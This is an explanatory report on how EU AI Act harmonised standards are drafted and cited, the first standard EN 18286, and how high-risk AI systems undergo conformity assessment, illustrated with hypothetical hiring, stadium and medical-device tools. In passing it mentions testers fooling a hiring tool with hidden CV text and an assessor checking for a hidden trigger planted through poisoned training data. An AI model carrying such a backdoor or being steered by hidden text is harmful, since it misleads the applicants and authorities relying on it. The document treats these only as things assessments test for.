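The Commission will assess the AI standards itself, using a checklist it agreed on with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A robustness standard would therefore have to specify, for example, how many words in a CV a tester may replace and how to choose them, so that two laboratories testing the same hiring tool get the same result. It would not have to set one pass mark for every product.

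According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who must show that the product does not comply. Suppose a market surveillance authority suspects that a hiring tool is too easy to manipulate. If the provider followed a cited robustness standard, the authority needs evidence that the tool still falls short of the Act. A provider that used its own methods would instead have to persuade the authority that they were good enough.

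The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard, usually called Annex ZA, shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the law. A provider that follows a standard on accuracy and robustness gets no presumption about cybersecurity, even though Article 15 requires all three. A provider that follows only part of a standard gets the presumption only for the requirements which that part covers.

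The presumption can also end. If the European Parliament or a member state thinks a cited standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, it can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Using standards is voluntary. A large developer with its own test laboratory may prefer its own methods, especially if a standard lags behind new attacks. Smaller companies have less choice. In a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance with product-safety law. For some biometric systems, the availability of standards also affects whether the provider needs an outside assessor.

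### Missed deadlines

The Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. JTC 21 missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline, which would have given companies over a year to apply the standards before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

The Commission expected the delay and was already collecting feedback on an amended request in February 2025, as its *Commission Implementing Decision of XXX on amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) shows. That month, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. These problems were serious because companies were supposed to be using the standards within months.

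The final version of the new request replaced the 2023 one and reflects the Act as adopted. It expires on 28 February 2027. If any standards are unfinished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue another, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as one adopted at the Commission's request.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry on its draft had a positive outcome.

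Skipping the vote saves time but weakens the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC said they would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group finds a loophole in a draft that most national bodies support, the first version could be published with the loophole in it. The Commission can still refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause the delay the measures were meant to prevent. CEN and CENELEC called the arrangement temporary and said they had consulted their institutional partners and the EU-funded groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

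The first standard took 349 days to go from public enquiry to citation by the Commission, which gives some idea of how long the later steps take. Its draft came out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted it 255 days later, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it 94 days after that, on 14 October 2026. At that pace, a draft would have to reach public enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard by 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start.

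Later standards may take less time, especially if they can go ahead without the vote. But a standard cited in November 2027 would be little help to a company that had to finish designing and testing its product by then. The start dates are fixed, so the high-risk rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

### EN 18286, the first standard

EN 18286 is the European standard on quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI. A quality management system is the written policies, procedures and instructions that a company uses to keep its work up to the required level. Article 17 of the Act requires every such provider to have one and lists thirteen elements, including procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a framework that makes named managers and staff responsible for them.

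Suppose the hiring-software company replaces the language model inside its product. Article 17 requires the company to have a procedure for managing changes to the system, which should specify who decides whether the new model needs another conformity assessment. The testing procedure should specify which accuracy and robustness tests the engineers must repeat. Staff have to record the results, and someone has to watch for complaints after the release. An auditor could later trace this change through the company's records. If the engineers had switched models without repeating the tests, the auditor would find a quality management failure, even if the new model worked well.

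EN 18286 is meant to make these obligations specific enough to check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining the quality management system, in any sector. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the October 2025 draft turned Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation and evidence throughout an AI system's life. To get the presumption of conformity, a provider has to comply with the mandatory clauses, which use the word "shall"; the rest of the text is guidance.

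The dates of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide. It lists Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 as the act that cited the standard.

Some providers need only part of EN 18286. Article 17 lets smaller companies implement a quality management system in proportion to their size, but they must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. Banks and other financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance are treated as meeting Article 17, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Companies in sectors with their own quality management rules, such as medical devices, can add the AI requirements to their existing system.

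Following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management systems, but not with the requirements for the product itself in Articles 8 to 15. This limit is easy to miss because the standard covers many of the same subjects. ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped write the standard, lists risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity among them in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A good procedure for testing robustness does not make a product robust, so a company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell a hiring tool that gets 29% of applications wrong under attack.

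ANEC expects the standard to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. It may do so indirectly, since a company that records its test results will find it harder to ignore bad ones. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration, because until the other standards arrive, providers have no agreed way to show that the product itself is accurate, fair or secure enough.

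The legal basis of the presumption is also somewhat uncertain. The European Commission's 2025 request described Article 40 as giving a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. Before the standard was cited, Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The question is unlikely to trouble providers much in practice, because a national authority would struggle to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission had reviewed and cited for this purpose.

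EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's checklist. The checklist calls for requirements on the design and properties of products, not on a company's competence or resources. But Article 17 is about the company, so a standard that supports it must also be about the company.

### The standards still to come

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, which JTC 21 has grouped into fewer documents. None except EN 18286 appears to have been cited by early December 2026. The table shows which questions about the hiring tool each could settle.

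| Subject | Article of the Act | A question it could settle for the hiring tool | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Who must approve a new language model before release? | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | How should the provider decide whether the remaining risk of manipulation is acceptable? | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Logging, with transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | What must the record of each ranking contain? | Planned for the end of 2026 |
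| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which changes to a CV must the test include? | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | How hard must testers try to fool the tool with hidden text? | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | How many past applications must the training data contain from each group? | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | Which differences between groups must the provider measure and correct? | Planned for the end of 2026 |
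| Conformity assessment | 43 | What evidence must the person checking the tool examine? | Planned for the end of 2026 |

"Planned" means when CEN and CENELEC aim to have the standards available. Citation follows the Commission's assessment, and for EN 18286 it took another three months.

The standards also depend on each other. The standard on accuracy and robustness builds on the one on risk management, because the appropriate level of robustness depends on which risks are acceptable. The standard on conformity assessment is of limited use until the others exist, because an assessor needs criteria to assess the product against. If one standard is late or the Commission rejects it, several others could become less useful.

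### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, could cover Article 17. It ruled the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. Many companies already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. European standards bodies normally prefer to adopt international standards, and adopting this one would have saved them a lot of work.

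ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the company's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, its provider might lose customers or face bad publicity, but it could reasonably treat this as a small business risk if few customers would notice. Under the Act, the provider would have to start with the harm to the applicants who lost their chance of a job.

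ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to consider how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but it leaves them a good deal of freedom to set their own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. Under the AI Act, a provider has to meet requirements that legislators set.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a head start because it already has documented procedures, internal audits and people responsible for them. According to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from BSI, the British national standards body, such companies can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing management system. The certificate does not prove that a company complies with the Act.

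### When the Commission can write the rules itself

If standards fail, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt *common specifications*, which are technical rules that it writes itself and which also give a presumption of conformity. It can do this only if two conditions are met. First, the standards organisations have refused its request for a standard, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. Second, no standard covering the same requirements has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable period.

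Common specifications are harder to depart from than standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them, in whole or in part, once it cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements.

The missed April 2025 deadline might have met the first condition for common specifications, but the Commission said in its February 2026 reply that it had no plans to adopt any. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment, and could meanwhile fill the gaps with guidance. Guidance is quicker to write, but it gives providers no presumption of conformity.

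The Commission's reluctance is understandable. It would need much of the same technical expertise that JTC 21 has gathered, and announcing competing rules might discourage the experts from finishing theirs. But the threat weakens as the Commission waits. If it rejected the robustness standard in mid-2027, it would have only a few months to consult on, write and adopt an alternative before the Act's requirements applied to the first high-risk systems.

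### Who writes the standards

The standards will have legal effects, but a committee of mostly unnamed experts drafts them in private. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues that this gives large technology companies too much influence over the rules they must follow. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the standards bodies dealing with AI as heavily skewed towards the tech industry.

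The group identified 143 members of JTC 21. According to Euronews (2025), 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google had at least three and Amazon had two.

The Commission, by contrast, cites a March 2025 questionnaire, which CEN-CENELEC keeps on an internal platform, as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be correct if the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. Only the 54 company representatives, 38% of the 143 members, would then be on the industry side, leaving 62% for everyone else. Whether consultants belong with industry depends on who pays them, and JTC 21 does not publish that information.

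A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a charity may have one person covering several committees. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of standardisation work are among the main difficulties for groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The EU gives them grants to take part. For all standardisation work, not just AI, ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000.

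Some of these groups hold influential positions in JTC 21, so a few technology companies do not have full control of the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

The Commission defends industry's role in drafting the standards by arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies will be the main users. This is a strong argument for letting companies participate, but a weaker one for leaving them to decide which harms to other people are acceptable.

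### Fundamental rights as a technical question

Harmonised standards traditionally concern safety, such as how much force a toy must withstand before a small part breaks off. People may disagree about the threshold, but they usually agree on what the test is for. The AI standards must also address fundamental rights, where the main disagreement can be over which test to use.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 400 in the first group and 300 in the second are qualified. A hiring tool that identified the qualified applicants without error would recommend 40% of the first group and 30% of the second, so the second group's rate would be 75% of the first's. The tool would fail a standard that required at least 80%, but it would pass one that compared only error rates, even if "qualified" meant having experience that employers had long denied to the second group.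 Engineers can calculate both measures, but they have no special authority to decide which one is fair.

*Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Galvagna, 2023), concluded that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The Ombudsman made a similar point in her September 2025 letter, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Answering questions from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) conceded that bringing fundamental rights into product-safety law might appear to be a new challenge.

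In the same answers, the Commission wrote that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. That was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice had described the Commission as closely monitoring the work on harmonised standards. In 2026, the Commission acknowledged to the Ombudsman that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the results, but maintained that it could not interfere with technical content as long as the standards complied with the law.

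This distinction works well for a test of electrical insulation but is less convincing for a bias standard, where the choice of measure determines how much protection people get. The Commission should therefore treat that choice as a legal question when it assesses the standard.

### What the public can see

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who else was involved, or whom those people work for, when they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes. The Commission says the online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Readers of a finished standard therefore cannot find out whether a clause came from a university, a trade union or a company that sells the product.

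CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was customary for other standards, citing the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had reached its eleventh edition by November 2025. It helps outsiders follow the work, but it can't replace minutes that show who argued for what.

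Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with published affiliations and declarations of interest. The Commission objects that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That objection is reasonable, but it applies only to the no-conflict rule, and JTC 21 could publish its members' employers and clients without excluding anyone.

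National standards bodies sell European standards and depend partly on the income, so people have often had to pay to read rules with legal effect. In March 2024, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won a case at the Court of Justice over access to harmonised standards. The Court held that the standards they had requested were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

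The Commission interprets the ruling as applying once the Official Journal has cited a standard. EN 18286 was cited on 14 October 2026, so the Commission should now have to give it to anyone who requests access. People may not be allowed to republish it, since CEN and CENELEC still claim copyright. The Commission also considers that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, so people can insist on reading a standard free of charge only when it is too late to influence that version. It considers that disclosing such material would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests.

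In April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss how the Commission would handle requests for these documents and whether it had legal means to require more openness.

### The Ombudsman's decision

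Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. She closed case 1974/2025 on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration by the Commission. She found that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, that it reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

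The European Ombudsman was less satisfied with the transparency of the process. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get the standards organisations to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. The headline of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) emphasises this part of the decision.

The Ombudsman found that the Commission's review has substance, which matters because that review is the main public check on what JTC 21 writes. The Ombudsman did not find that the process broke any rules, but shared Corporate Europe Observatory's concern about secrecy.

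The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. In February the Commission had said that the standards organisations' rules of procedure were internal matters for private bodies, and that any duty to disclose more would require assessing the effect on their business model. Because the remaining standards are due so soon, JTC 21 will probably finish most of them under the existing secrecy rules.

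## How a high-risk system is assessed before it is sold

Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk, so outsiders might not check either judgement until customers are using the product.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

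Classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an AI assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider could not avoid this classification by forbidding CV sorting in its terms of service if its advertising shows a recruiter using the assistant to sort CVs.

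Whether AI in a product is high-risk often depends on whether it is a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although its purpose is to save energy, it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is discomfort or a higher bill. The AI Omnibus reworded the definition after the Commission's draft came out but kept this distinction.

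A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. As the paragraph is worded, a provider can rely on any one of four conditions:

| Condition | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Software copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table |
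| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Software polishes an interview report that a recruiter has written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Software points out that a recruiter was stricter this month than last |
| It performs a preparatory task | Software translates applications before a recruiter reads them |

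The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. Software that scores applicants almost always does this. Even the third example in the table may count as profiling, because software that compares a recruiter's decisions over time could be evaluating the recruiter.

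Providers cannot easily avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines exempt a component only if it can really be separated from the rest, does purely procedural or preparatory work and plays no part in the high-risk use. The same test applies to AI agents that work together. If one agent summarises CVs, another compares the summaries with the job description and a third drafts a shortlist, the provider could not exempt the first agent on the grounds that it only summarises.

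The Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The final guidelines will not bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

### What exempt providers must disclose

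A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before it releases the system, and give the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the legislators kept it in a shorter form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

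The entry must still name the provider and the system, describe the system's purpose and state which of the four conditions applies. It no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. A journalist will therefore be able to find out that a provider says its recruitment product performs a "preparatory task", but not why the provider thinks so. An authority can still request the reasons.

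Some evidence suggests that companies find it hard to classify their AI systems, which the Act requires them to do themselves. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI tested a draft of the Act on 106 AI systems used in companies. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The draft differed from the law now in force, so the percentages are out of date, but 40% is a large share to leave unclassified, especially as many of the systems were ordinary business software.

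New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that compliance can be hard to check when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Employers that use such tools must publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each could decide that its software fell outside the law's definition without telling anyone.

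The EU register partly avoids this problem because a provider that claims the exemption has to do so under its own name. The register does not cover providers that believe their product falls outside Annex III altogether, because they have nothing to register.

### The routes of Article 43

Once a provider knows that its system is high-risk, Article 43 determines who assesses it.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
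|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied standards covering the requirements | Provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII | Optional |
| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Annex VII | Required |
| All other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and exams | Annex VI | None |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements | Depends on that law |
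| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and machinery | The procedure in the product's own law | Depends on that law |

*Internal control* under Annex VI has three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. The provider then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies with Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The system does not need a certificate from an outside body before it is sold.

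Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider may choose any notified body designated for its type of system, but must declare in writing that it has not applied to another at the same time. Notified bodies must also tell each other about the certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor.

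The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs this for its work. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Leaving the model until last protects trade secrets but somewhat limits the assessment. For example, an assessor looking for a hidden trigger planted through poisoned data might want access to the model from the start.

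If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. Otherwise, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Providers can appeal the notified body's decision.

After issuing the certificate, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again during these audits. If it finds that the AI system no longer complies, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the notified body sets.

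### A hiring tool

The hypothetical software from earlier sections marks job applications as suitable or unsuitable. Annex III lists AI that analyses and filters job applications. The software evaluates applicants using their personal data, so it profiles them and the exemption does not apply. The provider must use internal control. It cannot get an Annex VII certificate instead, although it can pay a consultant for a private review.

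The provider's compliance staff begin with the quality management system. Following EN 18286, the only AI standard cited so far, gives them a presumption of conformity for this part. They then check the technical documentation against each requirement. The product passes on robustness because it scored 71% under attack, above the 70% threshold the engineers had set in advance, but it scored only 60% for applicants with foreign degrees.

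The staff have to judge whether that is acceptable. They might send the product back to the engineers or, with a launch date approaching, decide that a warning in the instructions is enough. The Act requires them to record their reasoning, but no one outside the company has to read it before the product is sold.

If the system passes the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds a digital CE marking that customers can easily reach from the software's interface. Finally, it registers itself and the product in the EU database. It can then start selling without a waiting period or anyone's approval.

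The database entry is more useful to the public than the exempt provider's. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, it must include a basic description of the data the system uses and how it works, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. Article 13 provides the instructions only to deployers, but a rejected applicant could also read them in the database, including the 60% if the provider has reported it. An employer that is a public authority must also register that it uses the tool. Private employers have no such duty, so an applicant would first have to learn which product the company uses.

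### A remote biometric identification system

Suppose another company sells cameras and software that recognise banned supporters at football stadiums, in countries whose law allows this. Annex III lists remote biometric identification in its first point, so the provider's route depends on the standards:

| Situation when the provider seeks assessment | Route |
|---|---|
| Cited standards cover all of Articles 8 to 15, and the provider has followed them in full | Its choice of internal control or a notified body |
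| There is no cited standard on cybersecurity, and no common specification by the Commission | Notified body |
| A robustness standard exists, but the provider prefers its own test method | Notified body |
| The Commission has cited the robustness standard with a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part |
| A common specification fills the gap, but the provider has not followed it | Notified body |

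The second row is partly an interpretation. Article 43 requires a notified body where harmonised standards "do not exist", but it does not specify what happens if six requirements have a standard and the seventh does not. The natural reading is that one missing standard is enough to require a notified body, because the provider cannot use standards to demonstrate compliance with a requirement that no standard covers.

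If the rules applied today, every provider of such a system would need a notified body, since EN 18286 covers none of the product requirements. Whether they need one in December 2027 will depend on how many of the remaining standards the Commission has cited by then. A company planning to sell a stadium system in early 2028 cannot yet know which route it will have to take, and would be wise to contact a notified body anyway.

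The provider might state in its documentation that the system recognises 90% of banned supporters and wrongly flags 0.1% of other visitors. In a crowd of 40,000 that includes 20 banned supporters, it would correctly flag 18 people and wrongly flag about 40. More than two thirds of its alarms would be false, despite the low error rate. The notified body would want to know what stewards do with an alarm, how two competent people verify each match as Article 14 requires, and whether the 0.1% error rate is the same for people of different ages and skin colours. If the provider had tested mostly young white men, the notified body could order further tests or run its own. If the training data had the same gap, the body could refuse the certificate until the provider had retrained the system.

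With a certificate, the provider signs the declaration, puts the notified body's identification number next to the CE marking and registers the system.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body under Annex VII. The same authority would then approve the system and have to investigate it if it later failed, and could be reluctant to admit that it had missed something. The system's database entry contains less information and goes into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

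A market surveillance authority can authorise the use of a system before its assessment is complete, provided it concludes that the system meets the requirements. The authorisation is for a limited time and only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police can start using the system first and request authorisation during or after use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

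The AI Office becomes responsible for the assessment if the biometric system runs on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, or is part of a very large online platform. The European Union's amending law then requires the Commission to assign the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

### AI in a medical device

A third company sells software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must generally assess software that provides information for diagnosis, and this requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Simpler medical software that manufacturers may certify themselves does not become high-risk by this route.

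The company needs only one assessment. The notified body that checks the software as a medical device also checks it against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and examines the quality management system required by Article 17. As in the stadium case, it can see data, demand tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself. The company may combine the documentation and tests for both laws. It signs one declaration, and one CE marking covers both laws.

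The notified body would have to consider some questions that a traditional medical review might treat only briefly, such as what happens when a hospital buys a different scanner, and whether radiologists still notice the software's mistakes after months of seeing it get most scans right. The company does not have to enter the software in the AI Act's database, which is for Annex III systems.

A product can fall under both annexes. Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first is on the Annex III list and would normally be assessed through internal control, but it may also be a medical device. The AI Omnibus settled that the assessment procedure for medical devices then applies. On a plain reading of the dates, though, such software would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, eight months before other medical AI.

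For some other products in Section A, such as toys, manufacturers can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards for the product. Under Article 43(3), they keep this option for a product with high-risk AI only if they also follow standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. Under the same paragraph, as amended, high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. These two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing. The second probably means only that including AI is not in itself a reason to involve a notified body.

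Machinery is now in Section B, so a manufacturer of an industrial robot will follow the Machinery Regulation's own assessment procedure. That regulation already requires a notified body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Until the regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those cited under the AI Act.

### When a change requires a new assessment

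A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This applies even if only current customers will use the new version. A customer that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties, including the assessment.

Providers can therefore avoid some new assessments by documenting planned changes in advance. The hiring company could state in its technical documentation that it will retrain the model every March, using the same design and new applications from the same sources, and will release the new version only if accuracy stays above 93% and robust accuracy above 70%. If the next version meets those conditions, the change was foreseen and the original assessment still holds.

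Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes from a new assessment only for systems that "continue to learn" after release, which a model retrained once a year arguably does not. But the general definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned, so planned retraining is exempt anyway. A provider could abuse this by planning too broadly. An authority should not accept a statement that the company "may update the model from time to time", because it covers every possible change without any of them having been tested.

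Updates to an underlying model are harder to plan for. Suppose the hiring company rents a language model and the developer replaces it with a new version at two months' notice. The company could have foreseen an update, but not how the new model would behave, so it has to repeat its tests. If robust accuracy falls from 71% to 66%, the change affects compliance and the company cannot continue as before. The average might also rise to 75% while the result for foreign degrees falls to 50%, and a company that retests only the average would miss that fall.

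With internal control, the company may be able to reassess the product within the two months. The stadium company, however, must tell its notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the company wanted to release such an update every month and each decision took six weeks, the notified body would fall behind unless it worked on several at once. The company would probably combine its updates into larger, less frequent ones, so known security weaknesses would go unfixed for longer.

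The rule is also hard to apply to AI agents, because their behaviour can change without anyone modifying them. Suppose a recruitment agent stores notes on past cases and can use any tool the employer connects. Six months after the assessment, it may have thousands of notes on which candidates recruiters preferred, and access to an email account that did not exist when the provider tested the agent. The definition covers "a change to an AI system", but it is unclear whether new notes or a newly connected tool count as one.

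The provider can limit the problem by fixing in advance what the agent may store and which tools it may use, and testing it at those limits. The assessment would then cover a range of behaviour instead of one version. This works better for a narrow agent than a general one, because nobody can test every combination of tools a customer might connect.

### Who may act as a notified body

A testing company that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its country. It needs staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and the Act's requirements, and liability insurance unless the state carries the risk. It must be independent of the providers it assesses and their competitors, and may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to its designation if it has an accreditation certificate,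 and two months if it does not.

The AI Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Some codes refer to a product law or a biometric use, and others to a type of technology, such as machine learning for text, machine learning for images, or generative AI. The stadium company would need a body designated for both remote biometric identification and systems that process images and video. The last code covers emerging technologies, including agents, for which experienced assessors are likely to be scarce.

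The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but member states were slow to implement them, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies and the codes that show what each may assess. The codes matter more than the number of bodies, because a provider of facial recognition cannot use a body designated only for medical devices.

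The AI Omnibus also tried to speed up designation for bodies that already assess products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. Where the product law provides for it, they can apply once and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. They need only one designation under the AI Act, however many of those product laws they work with. In the meantime, they may assess high-risk AI in these products if their existing designation included a check of their independence and competence in the field. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

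The recital describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products apply in August 2028. A body that applied in January 2028 and was still waiting in August could have no power to assess the breast-scan software. Article 43(3), however, sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Since recitals do not override the articles, such a body can probably keep assessing products, but manufacturers would benefit from a clear statement by the Commission.

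Biometric systems have no comparable interim arrangement, because no earlier product law created notified bodies for them. If the standards are incomplete in December 2027 and no notified body holds the right code, a company could have no lawful way to sell a new biometric system for stadiums, however good it is.

### The warning from medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation shows what can happen when a law needs more assessors than exist. It began to apply in May 2021 and required manufacturers to obtain new certificates for devices already on sale. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the old rules.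 Legislators then extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

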